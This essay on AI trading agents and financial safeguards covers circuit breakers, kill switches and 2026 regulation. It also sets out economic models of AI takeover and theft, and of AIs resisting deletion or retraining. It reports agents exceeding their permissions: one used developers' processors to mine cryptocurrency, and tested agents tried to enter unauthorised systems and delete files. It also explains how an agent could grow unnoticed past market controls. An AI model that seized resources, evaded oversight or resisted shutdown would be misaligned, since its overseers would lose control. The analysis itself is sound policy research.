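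Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common trading halt. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on China, they closed out more than $19 billion of leveraged positions in about a day. An exchange closes such a position automatically when the trader's collateral runs low, and each forced sale can set off the next. A shared pause would have given traders time to add collateral, but no authority could have imposed one on markets that trade around the clock in many countries.

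Some exchanges also ran short of money to pay the winners, so they closed profitable positions too, as an emergency measure to protect themselves. A market maker who owned bitcoin and had bet against it elsewhere, to be safe whichever way the price moved, could have the winning bet closed and be left holding bitcoin as its price fell.

### Does a halt attract the price?

If traders expect a halt, some will want to sell before it starts, and their selling may cause it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

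*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) shows how an approaching trading halt can push prices down even if nobody panics. Its model has optimistic and pessimistic investors. Suppose the optimists think a market index is worth $100, the pessimists think $90, and the optimists have nine-tenths of the wealth. While they can trade, the price is close to the average weighted by wealth, or $99. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. During a halt, they couldn't sell shares to repay that debt, however bad the news became, so they sell and repay it before the halt begins. Only the pessimists can buy those shares, so the price falls to about $90.

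A small group can therefore set the price at the moment of the halt. If the two groups were equally rich, the price would fall only from $95 to $90, so the distortion is greatest when pessimists have little of the wealth. Investors anticipate the drop, which lowers prices and makes them more volatile well before the halt, and this makes the halt more likely. In the basic model, the market closes for the rest of the day, so the model probably overstates the effect of a 15-minute pause.

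Showing that the effect exists in real markets is difficult, because a price near a threshold often reaches it anyway. If prices follow a random walk, the chance that they fall by a further d percent at some point in the day is

2 × [1 − Φ(d / s)]

where s is the volatility for the rest of the day and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s at 3%, a market that has just fallen 5% has about a 50% chance of reaching 7%. A market that has just fallen 7% has less than a 5% chance of reaching 13%. China's two thresholds were only 2 points apart and America's are 6, so much of the difference between January 2016 and March 2020 needs no magnet. A fall of 2 points within a minute or two is harder to explain that way, and a rush to sell is the likeliest reason for it.

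Findings on individual stocks are also mixed. On the Taiwan exchange, Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices accelerated toward the daily upper limit, but only weakly toward the lower one. In Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction, Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such acceleration. Being caught by a limit costs a trader much less if trading resumes within minutes. Short pauses with widely spaced thresholds therefore seem fairly safe, and the case against long closures is stronger.

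### Brunnermeier's argument against relying on the off switch

This evidence all comes from markets where people could eventually work out what had happened. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a 2026 paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, Markus Brunnermeier considers what would happen if they couldn't.

Economists usually study asymmetric information, where one party knows a fact that the other doesn't. A buyer may not know that a used car has a bad gearbox, but knows what a gearbox is and can pay a mechanic to look. Brunnermeier describes a deeper problem, asymmetric understanding, in which one party reliably predicts how the other will respond but is systematically misread in return. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may predict people well, but people can't translate an AI's decision rule into concepts they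 share.

His main example is the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators took AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and only later recognised that it was strong. Being hard to explain isn't enough to create this asymmetry, since an erratic program is also hard to explain but understands nothing. The AI must also understand its opponents and adapt to them.

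Anyone who buys during a sudden price fall needs some idea of what caused it. If AI agents caused the fall for reasons nobody else can follow, Brunnermeier expects human traders to stay out, leaving fewer buyers when they are most needed. Circuit breakers have worked partly because they gave people time to understand events and let slower investors enter the market. An AI agent would treat a halt as one more rule to exploit. It might trigger a halt to lock rivals into their positions, or prepare for the auction that follows, or sell before the halt and strengthen the magnet effect.

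He thinks a kill switch for AI trading might cause more chaos than it prevents. Shutting the programs off would leave hedges half finished, trigger demands for collateral and remove most offers to buy and sell, which now come from algorithms. He calls the switch an illusion because using it would do too much damage once the market depends on such programs. He compares this with electronic payments, which cash could no longer replace.

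His remedy is to set up separate markets in advance, one for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI market fails, trading can move to the slow one, so a regulator could switch the AI market off without halting all trading. The slow market would also keep human traders in practice, which it needs to remain a usable fallback.

Brunnermeier presents this as a bad scenario to prepare for, not a forecast, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the dangers. He has no data showing that trading agents understand people better than people understand them. The language models that lost money by trading too often showed little sign of such an advantage. Even in Go, the gap in understanding soon closed as commentators learned why the move was good.

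The argument about halts doesn't depend on one side understanding more than the other. Exchanges publish the thresholds, so any competent program can plan around them. Large stocks are protected because moving them is expensive: a trader who pushes a price down 5% has to sell at lower and lower prices along the way. A trader with a much larger position in derivatives could still gain overall, as India's regulator alleges Jane Street did. Small stocks and thinly traded funds are also cheaper to push.

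The argument about kill switches is convincing for AI trading as a whole but not for one firm. Knight handled about a tenth of US share trading, and the market went on without it. The cryptocurrency exchanges that closed winning positions in October 2025 caused the kind of broken hedges that Brunnermeier fears, without switching any trader off. A regulator therefore has far more freedom to stop an agent while it is one of many, which is a reason to limit how much of the market any one agent or model supplies.

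### What separate markets would cost

Splitting a market makes each part less liquid. Suppose a fifth of the trading in a stock from the example, with $1 billion of daily trading and 2% volatility, moves to the slow venue. Under the square-root law, a $1 million order has an impact of about 6.3 basis points in the single market, but would have an impact of about 14 in the slow venue and 7 in the AI venue. A pension fund in the slow venue would pay more than twice as much in market impact every day for protection in rare emergencies. In one of those emergencies, the slow venue would suddenly have to handle five times its usual volume.

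As partial compensation, market makers in the slow venue would face less risk and could quote better prices if the best-informed agents couldn't enter. Those agents would also lose some of the uninformed traders they profit from. In Kyle's model, their profit would halve if half of the uninformed trading left. Separation could therefore hold back a profitable agent even on days when nothing went wrong.

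It would be hard to keep AI out of the slow venue, because a person there could type in orders that an AI recommended and no exchange could tell. Prices in the two venues would also drift apart unless somebody traded between them, and AI agents would be best equipped to do that. Without those trades, the slow venue's prices would be unreliable, but the trades would also let a crash in the other venue spread to it.

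### What regulators proposed in 2026

Regulators are mostly still studying the problem. In *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026), the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, asked whether market infrastructure is still suited to increasingly autonomous models. It wants clear standards of accountability before firms deploy trading agents at scale, and closer supervision of opaque systems than of well-governed ones. Firms would stay fully responsible for what their systems do. The AFM also raises the possibility of new powers to act when several models together disrupt the market, even if each is behaving properly, but doesn't say what those powers would be.

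The Bank of England has gone furthest towards a new kind of halt. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament in April it was testing how AI agents might herd, and rejected a committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In her June speech *Agents of change*, deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding.

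Those simulations can also test remedies. Breeden mentioned building public policy goals into agents' objectives and adding guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. She left open whether such guardrails are needed. They are close to the switch Brunnermeier criticised two months later. If the Bank's simulations include market makers that depend on AI, they could help test whether his objection holds.

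In June, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published draft guidance titled *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The draft defines a kill switch as anything from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the AI to people. A gradual handover would avoid some of the damage from a sudden stop. The draft also suggests giving each agent its own identifier, restricting what it can connect to, and requiring human approval for transactions above a certain value. It recommends that firms investigate when the people approving an agent's decisions never change any of them.

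The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final version, on 15 October 2026. It says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes one of the FSB's case studies, in which people manipulated a large life insurer's agents during tests into trying to enter systems the agents weren't authorised to use. One agent also tried to delete files.

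The guidance is voluntary. When the FSB (2026) released the draft, it said it hadn't developed the practices to address recent risks from the most advanced models, though some of the practices would help. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the FSB's chair has since described cyberattacks using such models as the most immediate concern for the financial system, which makes trading agents a lower priority.

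It is difficult to decide which orders should need human approval. If the example agent's owner had to approve every order above $1 million, the agent's first orders, at $20,000 each, would never need approval. At its most profitable size, the agent would make 500 purchases and 500 sales a day at $4.4 million each, or one order every 23 seconds while the market is open. Nobody could judge them properly at that rate, and the agent could avoid the rule by splitting each order into five. Brunnermeier adds that a person who can't understand a decision approves it blindly, so somebody is liable but nobody has control. Breeden also thinks it is unrealistic to have a human approve everything agents do.

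### Growth that sets off no alarm

Large price moves trigger halts, and orders that look wrong trigger pre-trade limits. An agent that makes money steadily triggers neither. At its most profitable size, the example agent moves each stock by about 13 basis points a day, while the price bands are 500 basis points from the recent average. It could grow from $10 million to $2.2 billion over 15 years without triggering a pause. Its broker would raise its credit limit along the way, as brokers do for successful customers. If the agent were gathering money for purposes its owner never chose, none of these controls would distinguish it from a well-run fund.

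Position limits would restrict the agent directly. American regulators cap how many futures contracts a trader can hold in some commodities, but there is no general cap on shares. If the example agent could hold at most $1 million of each stock, it would invest $500 million instead of $2.2 billion. Its maximum profit would fall from $373 million a year to about $172 million. Profit would fall proportionally less than investment because smaller orders move prices less. The cap would also restrict honest funds with good information, which would make prices less accurate, and it would work only if regulators knew which accounts belonged to the same agent.

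They wouldn't learn this from ownership disclosures. US investors must report when they hold more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares, a rule that matters mainly for takeovers. For a company worth $200 billion whose stock trades $1 billion a day, a 5% stake would be $10 billion, and the example agent would never hold more than about $4.4 million. Large investment managers have also had to list their shareholdings every quarter since the 1970s, but if an agent replaced its portfolio daily, the list would show its holdings for only one of the quarter's roughly 63 trading days.

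Identifying large traders is more promising. Since 2011 the SEC has required anyone who trades $20 million of US-listed shares in a day, or $200 million in a month, to register and give their brokers an identification number. The example agent sells $10 million of shares and buys another $10 million every day, so its owner would have to register almost immediately. The SEC could then add up its trading across all its brokers. In Europe, firms' transaction reports must include a code for any algorithm that made the investment decision. If regulators added the underlying AI model to such records, they could measure how much trading depended on the same model.

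These records show who is trading, but not where the profits go or whether the registered owner can still withdraw them. To learn that, a regulator or bank would have to trace money leaving the account. It could, for instance, check periodically that the owner can reduce the agent's capital and that the agent isn't paying for computing power nobody ordered. An agent could also avoid the records by trading elsewhere. The models in Alpha Arena traded on a cryptocurrency exchange that requires only a digital wallet, which doesn't have to belong to a person.

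## When an AI would trade and when it would take

Prices and rivals limit an agent only while it pays for what it gets. An agent that buys shares pushes up their price, which makes each extra share more expensive, but this doesn't limit an agent that steals them. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents sometimes obtained resources or access that their operators hadn't allowed, as when ROME used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency during training. A more capable agent might be harder to stop, and then it would matter whether it still had its own reasons to trade.

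### The probability at which theft stops paying

Thompson models an AI that wants zinc, which people own, and doesn't care about people's welfare. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it, and people can punish a theft or let it go. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and goes unpunished, because it gets the zinc without paying for it. Buying is the next best outcome, and a punished theft leaves the AI with a loss. If the AI is sure that people will punish a theft, it buys.

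The threat works only if punishing costs people less than the theft does. Suppose the AI steals $8 million of zinc. People will recover it and impose a penalty if that would cost them $3 million, but if it would cost $12 million, they are better off accepting the loss, and an AI that knows this will steal. In *44*, an interview with the law professor Peter Salib, the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025) says that somebody stole his phone in Britain and that he will probably let it go, because pursuing it would cost more than the phone.

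An AI could exploit this by stealing small amounts. If it took $500 from each of a million people, it would have $500 million, and no victim would have a good reason to sue. Thompson expects people to tolerate some theft by AIs, just as they tolerate some crime. But the model contains only one theft, and a government that expects many more has a reason to punish the first at a loss to deter the rest.

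Punishment in this model either always follows or never does. Real thieves face a probability, which is easy to add. Let S be the AI's gain from an unpunished theft, E its gain from buying, P its loss if people punish it, and q the probability that they do. Theft pays less than buying when (1 − q) × S − q × P is less than E, which means

q > (S − E) / (S + P)

Suppose the example agent wants processors that are worth $10 million to it and cost $8 million. Buying them gains it $2 million, and stealing them gains it $10 million if it isn't caught. If a caught thief has to return the processors and pay a $10 million fine, buying is the better choice once the chance of being caught exceeds 40%. At 30%, stealing would still gain $4 million on average, twice as much as buying.

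| Penalty, besides returning the processors | Probability at which theft stops paying |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| $10 million | 40% |
| $100 million | 7.3% |
| $2.2 billion | 0.4% |

A fine can't exceed what the agent has, so deterring an agent with no money of its own takes a very high chance of punishment. An agent that has honestly built up $2.2 billion has far more to lose. Wealth makes an agent easier to deter, as long as the authorities can still reach its money and the agent hasn't used it to avoid detection.

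Competition makes theft more tempting by limiting what an agent can gain from trade, so a competitive market needs better policing. If rival buyers bid the price of the processors up to $10 million, the agent gains nothing by buying them. With a $10 million fine, deterring theft then requires a 50% chance of catching the agent, up from 40%.

All this applies only to an agent that weighs the risk of punishment, which ROME may not have done.

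### AIs too strong to punish

Thompson then supposes that AIs are too strong for any government to punish. In the first such case, several AIs each control their own territory, and people can move some of their production from one to another. An AI can take everything at once, or it can skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. Suppose taking everything brings in $10 million in the first year but only $2 million a year after people have moved, while skimming brings in $6 million every year. With S, T and s for these three amounts in the order $10 million, $6 million and $2 million, the AI skims if its discount factor δ satisfies

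δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s) = (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5

In this model, competition between the AIs reduces theft but doesn't restore trade, because the AI never does better by paying. People's threat to leave works only if a rival takes less, which is an assumption built into the model. If the AIs colluded, people would have nowhere better to go.

In the next case, people can't escape at all, but the AI expects to live off their output for a long time. The economist Mancur Olson called this an encompassing interest. A ruler who can tax a country for decades loses by ruining it, because people who have lost everything have little reason to keep producing. The condition is the same as before, with a tax in place of skimming. Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient enough, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

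This protection fails if the AI can replace people. If it could seize everything and then earn $6 million a year using machines, the required discount factor would rise to 1, and the AI would seize everything however patient it was. Even while the AI still needs people, the protection is poor. Thompson accepts that such an AI might enslave them, and would feed, educate and treat them only as far as this raised their output.

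In the worst case, the AI deals with people only once, so it has no future income from them to protect. People can still refuse to produce more than they need to live on, so an AI that wants more zinc must pay for it in advance. They deliver it later because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. Suppose the zinc would be worth $10 million to the AI on delivery, and the AI could earn $8 million now by ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if it values a dollar at delivery at 80 cents or more today. Thompson adapts this argument from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Refusing to produce a surplus can protect only goods that don't exist yet. The AI could still take land, ore, power stations and finished processors, and if it could force people to work, it wouldn't need to pay them in advance.

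Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't credibly punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This conclusion is too reassuring because it assumes that people make something the AI wants. Thompson argues that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit any incidental damage. But an AI that had no use for people's work could still want the land and electricity they use.

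### Would an AI create a stronger helper?

An AI might have to become much stronger before it could take what it wanted, and becoming stronger could be dangerous for the AI too. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's earlier model of a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker without any loss, and people can't form coalitions. An AI that makes paperclips ends up with all resources if it is stronger than every person and could use even the last unit of resources to make more paperclips.

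Gans then assumes that the AI must pay to become stronger. Suppose 100 people, ranked by strength, have $1 million each. If overtaking each person costs $600,000, the AI gains $400,000 each time and takes everything. If overtaking the weakest person costs $20,000 and each later person costs $20,000 more than the last, overtaking the 50th costs as much as the AI gains from it. The AI stops there and leaves the stronger half alone. It must also be able to afford each step before taking it, so it needs some resources to begin with. An agent that had made money by trading could use it to pay for the first steps.

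Gans next assumes that the paperclip AI can no longer strengthen itself directly, but only by switching on a separate AI that specialises in gaining power. This helper would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would want resources for its own purposes, so it would take everything and leave the paperclip AI unable to make any paperclips. The paperclip AI couldn't control the helper, for the same reason that people can't control the paperclip AI. The paperclip AI therefore leaves the helper off, stays weak, and gets its resources by voluntary trade. It would still switch on helpers that only do research, because they couldn't seize anything from it.

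The AI might try giving the helper a safer goal, such as collecting resources, handing them over and shutting down. Gans doubts this would work, because the helper could never be certain it had finished and might keep gathering power in case it needed more.

The argument fails if the AI doesn't need a separate helper. Gans acknowledges that an AI able to improve itself while keeping its goals would go back to taking everything, and leaves open whether one could. For modest gains, the assumption that an AI needs a helper looks weak. ROME obtained extra computing power without creating another AI. An agent could also run copies of itself, which would probably share its goals more closely than a new specialist would, or it could buy equipment and hire people. But an AI that wasn't sure its goals would survive a complete redesign might well hold back, as Gans predicts.

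The model has only one AI, and adding rivals weakens the argument further. An AI that refused to create a powerful helper would avoid the danger of its own helper turning on it, but a competitor might switch one on first, and that helper could still threaten it.

### Letting AIs own property

Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who also argued that nobody will monopolise AI for long, think the law gives a capable AI too little to gain from peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can.

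Under current law, an AI belongs to its developer, who can delete or retrain it for having the wrong goals. A capable AI would have reason to resist, and people would then have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack. Threatening the AI with further punishment changes little, because it already expects deletion. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because there might be no court left to enforce it after a war.

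Courts can enforce small contracts, though. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If each side gains 3 from every such deal, then after 1,667 deals both have made more than the 5,000 they could have gained from a surprise attack, and they can keep trading.

That total leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more deals, but this holds only if the AI is very patient. If δ is the discount factor from one deal to the next, an endless series of deals is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only when δ is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, that is a discount factor of about 0.80 a year, which a long-lived AI could easily have. With one deal a year, hardly any agent would be patient enough. The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. With a 0.1% chance after each deal that the AI will stop needing people,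 the expected total is only 3,000, and a surprise attack is worth more.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, each side has to trust the other. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each. An AI that expects people to attack should still attack, because it gets 1,000 that way instead of nothing. Trading is the better choice only if it thinks people are at least 50% likely to trade too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant rights early, while people could still force AIs to work for nothing. People would then be giving up something valuable, which would make the grant a believable sign of peaceful intentions.

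If an AI owned property, courts could also confiscate it in proportion to the offence. In the processor example, an AI with $100 million at stake would buy rather than take, even if the chance of punishment were only 8%.

Critics worry that giving AIs rights would prevent people from switching off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and legal systems have ways to resolve those conflicts. It adds that AIs may cooperate less if people can delete them at will. But legal procedures take time, and software can do a lot of damage before they finish. Knight Capital's faulty software, for example, lost $10 million a minute.

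An AI might also trade peacefully until it was rich enough to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could lead a moderately powerful AI to do this, but they argue that without rights it would attack anyway. They would deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private. They would also set penalties according to how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if it had harmed nobody yet. Those rules would face the enforcement problem that Thompson describes, because people would have to keep paying to police an AI whose violations hadn't yet harmed them.

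### If people have little to sell

Trade prevents conflict between people and an AI only while people have something the AI wants. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people's advantages will shrink to physical work and tasks whose results are hard to measure. People would still have to check AI's work, but fewer and fewer experts would be able to do it.

Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic principle of comparative advantage. An AI that is better than people at everything may still hire them for jobs that would take its time away from more valuable work. Suppose repairing a server would use an hour of processor time that could otherwise earn the AI $100. The AI would pay a person up to $100 for the repair, even if the person took ten hours.

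But a person could earn at most $10 an hour, and that limit falls as computing gets cheaper. If an hour on a processor were worth $1, the limit would be 10 cents an hour. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites economic models in which wages fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work once AI can do every task. The gains from trade also may not be enough to live on. If AIs bid up the price of land and energy until food and shelter cost $150 a day, a person earning $100 a day would starve despite gaining from the trade.

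Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger. They write that an AI limited by energy will have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let people starve, while one limited by computer chips can give people its spare energy in exchange for work. They suggest that a powerful AI might end an energy shortage by developing fusion. This may not help for long, because an AI that is short of chips can build more factories, and both the factories and the chips use energy. Mohseni points out that the economics writer Noah Smith, whose argument for human jobs Salib and Goldstein adopt, makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into computing.

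People could live on what they own instead of what they earn, if AIs respected their ownership. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that property rights would protect AIs from one another as well as from people. In that case, an AI that helped seize people's property would weaken a rule that its own property depended on.

Rival AIs might still combine to deny property rights only to people. Salib and Goldstein cite a historical case of singling out one group, the Portuguese Inquisition's confiscation of assets from wealthy merchants with Jewish ancestry. Foreigners couldn't recover loans to imprisoned merchants, so they became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants in general. The confiscations continued despite the damage to trade because the king and nobility had little power over the Church. AIs might find it easier to combine than people do, since simple pricing programs have already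 learned to collude without communicating. Salib and Goldstein concede that if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, property rights might no longer give it a reason to keep the peace.

Peace could also leave people worse off than they were before AI, because each side in a negotiation insists only on what it could get if talks failed. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side would expect 40% from fighting, so neither would accept less in a deal. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it would expect 72% and people only 8%, so people might accept a deal that gave them 10%.

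Mohseni works out when people and an AI can both gain from working together. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before, leaving three-quarters for the AI. If the AI doesn't care about people, it gains from sharing only if their help is worth more to it than the quarter it gives up. Once it could take all the resources and produce 75% as much alone as it would with people's help, no division would benefit both sides.

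People would then have to rely on threats. In the same example, if the AI didn't need people, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what the AI could produce to deter it. That becomes harder as the AI grows more productive. Salib and Goldstein suggest preparing a way to cripple the production of advanced chips, which would hurt AIs much more than people. Even an unreliable off-switch would help, since it would make war riskier for the AI.

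Without such threats, Mohseni concludes, people stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them enough. Competition could undermine that care too. AIs that keep more resources for themselves can spread faster than those that share, unless keeping too much reliably brings a penalty. Customers could impose that penalty by switching to another AI, but only if they could tell how much theirs was keeping.

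## How competition pushes owners to give agents more freedom

An agent's chances to trade or steal depend largely on its owner, who decides which accounts it can use and which of its actions need approval. Approval takes time and money, so an owner who requires it may lose business to rivals who don't.

### How markets select firms

A practice can spread through a market even if nobody adopts it for good reasons. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they make a profit, whatever their motives. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Before long only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. To survive, a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Other firms then copy whatever the successful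 ones seem to have in common.

Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, since those that don't should eventually disappear. Blume and Easley, whose survey of selection among investors also covers firms, find his conclusion too strong. A market can select only among practices that somebody tries. They also cite a proof by Dutta and Radner that maximising expected profit doesn't give a firm its best chance of long-run survival. A profit-maximising firm pays its owners so much that a run of losses can bankrupt it.

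Luck can hide the danger for a long time, even if that result seems to favour careful firms. Alchian thought that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky. Suppose 100 firms let their agents act without approval, and each firm has a 1% chance a year of a ruinous accident. After ten years, about 90 will have had no accident and saved the cost of approval. A rival deciding whom to copy would see those 90 successes and could blame the ten or so failures on bad management.

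### From firms to AI agents

Hendrycks applies natural selection to the agents themselves. Natural selection requires that agents differ, that new agents resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI already meets these conditions to some extent, since companies choose among many models and developers build new versions from old ones.

It is less clear which traits selection would favour. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends this. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes earn more. A company is also more likely to keep using an agent that its daily operations depend on, because it cannot easily switch that agent off.

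Hendrycks describes a hypothetical scenario in which people check agents' work carefully at first, then stop after months or years without finding a mistake. Companies then give the agents vaguer goals, bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. His historical evidence is about AI design. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, while later learning systems are more capable and much harder to explain. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that customers will choose selfish agents. Customers have an obvious reason to avoid an agent that works against them, if they can recognise one.

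Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about whole chains of automated firms. In its main story, companies buy software that does managers' jobs, and those without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, and do so too fast for human banks and regulators to follow. By the time people realise that these companies' goals conflict with their own, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down.

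Critch describes several scenarios that end the same way. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks automate themselves. Stopping one company wouldn't help, because competitors would take its place. Countries have the same problem, since those with looser rules attract the automated companies and stricter ones must relax their rules or fall behind.

Nobody has observed the chain of firms these stories describe. Their least convincing step is the owners' loss of control. A company whose AI managers served its shareholders faithfully could produce just as efficiently and still spend the proceeds on what people want. The stories therefore depend on managers that don't serve the shareholders, or on boards that stop consulting their managers because each meeting slows the company down.

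*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society even if no AI tried to take it. People now influence the economy and the state partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because firms and governments need their work. If AI did the work, people would have less to spend, and a government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against limits on AI.

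The same paper predicts that companies with strict human oversight will be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. This step in the argument matters most for an agent's owner, but Kulveit and colleagues argue for it without measuring the disadvantage.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise against AI well beforehand, and politicians may respond. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect economic, political and cultural pressures to reinforce one another and weaken it. Jedlička's objection gives good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but much less reason to doubt that firms face this pressure.

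### A risk worth taking only for the firm

Suppose a trading firm with $100 million of capital requires human approval for its agents' orders. Removing this requirement would earn the firm an extra $5 million a year, through lower costs and faster trades, but would create a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs $1 billion. The law limits the owners' liability to the firm's capital, so customers, lenders and other traders would bear the remaining $900 million.

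The firm therefore expects to lose $1 million a year from accidents, while society as a whole expects to lose $10 million. Removing approval leaves the firm $4 million a year better off on average and society $5 million worse off, so the firm goes ahead. It would keep approval only if it had much more to lose.

| What the firm would lose in an accident | Its expected loss per year | Its net gain from removing approval |
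|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $4 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | $0 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | −$5 million |

A firm that fails also loses its future profits. If those were worth another $450 million, the owners would have $550 million at stake and would keep approval. But once rivals have driven the firm's rent to zero, the owners again have only $100 million to lose. Competition that caps an agent's earnings can therefore also make its owner more careless.

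Competition also pressures firms to remove approval just to maintain their profits. If every other firm removes approval and passes the $5 million saving on to its customers, those firms earn no more than before, but a firm that keeps approval earns $5 million less. Even if firms never copied each other, the careless ones could come to dominate. Suppose each careless firm reinvested the $5 million, which is 5% of its capital, every year instead of passing it on. After ten years, the careless firms' combined capital would have grown 47% more than that of the careful firms, even counting the tenth of them that had failed.

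*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar gap between private and shared costs. Laid-off workers spend less, but each firm bears only part of the lost sales. For example, suppose an industry has ten firms, and each could save $3 million by replacing its workers with AI. If each round of layoffs costs the industry $4 million in profits from lost sales, spread evenly, the firm that makes them loses $0.4 million and gains $2.6 million overall. If all ten do it, each saves $3 million but loses $4 million. The problem is worst in industries with many small firms and very capable AI, because each firm then bears less of the damage.

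In that model, a voluntary agreement to limit automation would need outside enforcement, because each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do. But the model covers only a single period, so it leaves out the threat of later retaliation that lets rivals keep prices high. Firms that compete for years might limit automation in the same way if they could see whether the others were complying. However, an explicit agreement could violate antitrust law.

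### How much owners have delegated

Agents are already common in finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52% of 352 financial firms were using or testing agentic AI, with 23% past the trial stage and 29% still running trials. The share using or testing it was 57% among financial technology companies and 45% among traditional institutions. According to Fintech News, the survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026, before companies released most of this year's agents.

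These figures show that agents have spread, but not that firms have stopped approving the agents' actions. An agent that drafts a report for an employee to check counts the same as one that trades. Four of the five most common uses of AI in the survey were back-office functions. It is also unclear whether AI gives its users the advantage that selection requires, since 40% of firms said it had raised their profits and 43% saw no change.

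Firms are adopting AI despite worrying about it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reports that 55% of firms named the loss of human oversight among the main risks. Traditional institutions were more worried about it than regulators, by 60% to 42%. Competitive pressure would explain why firms are adopting AI anyway, but so would a belief that the risk is manageable.

Consumers have begun to delegate spending too. In June 2026, agents in commerce typically only recommended products, Seers reported for Reuters. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can make purchases and send emails through accounts the user connects, and can act without waiting for a request. OpenAI launched them for its more expensive subscriptions in September and on 2 December extended them to people paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,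 said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

Competition probably helped these products reach the public quickly. But we can't tell from the number of accounts how many people let an agent buy things without asking, or how much those agents spend. People who allow this mostly risk their own money, so they have more reason to be careful than the trading firm in the example.

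### Why some firms hold back

Supervision can be profitable in itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 2020 model by Athey and colleagues in which workers put less effort into gathering information when an AI usually makes the decision. For instance, a loan officer who expects software to decide has little reason to visit the borrower's factory. A firm may therefore do best by leaving the decision to people, even if the AI predicts better.

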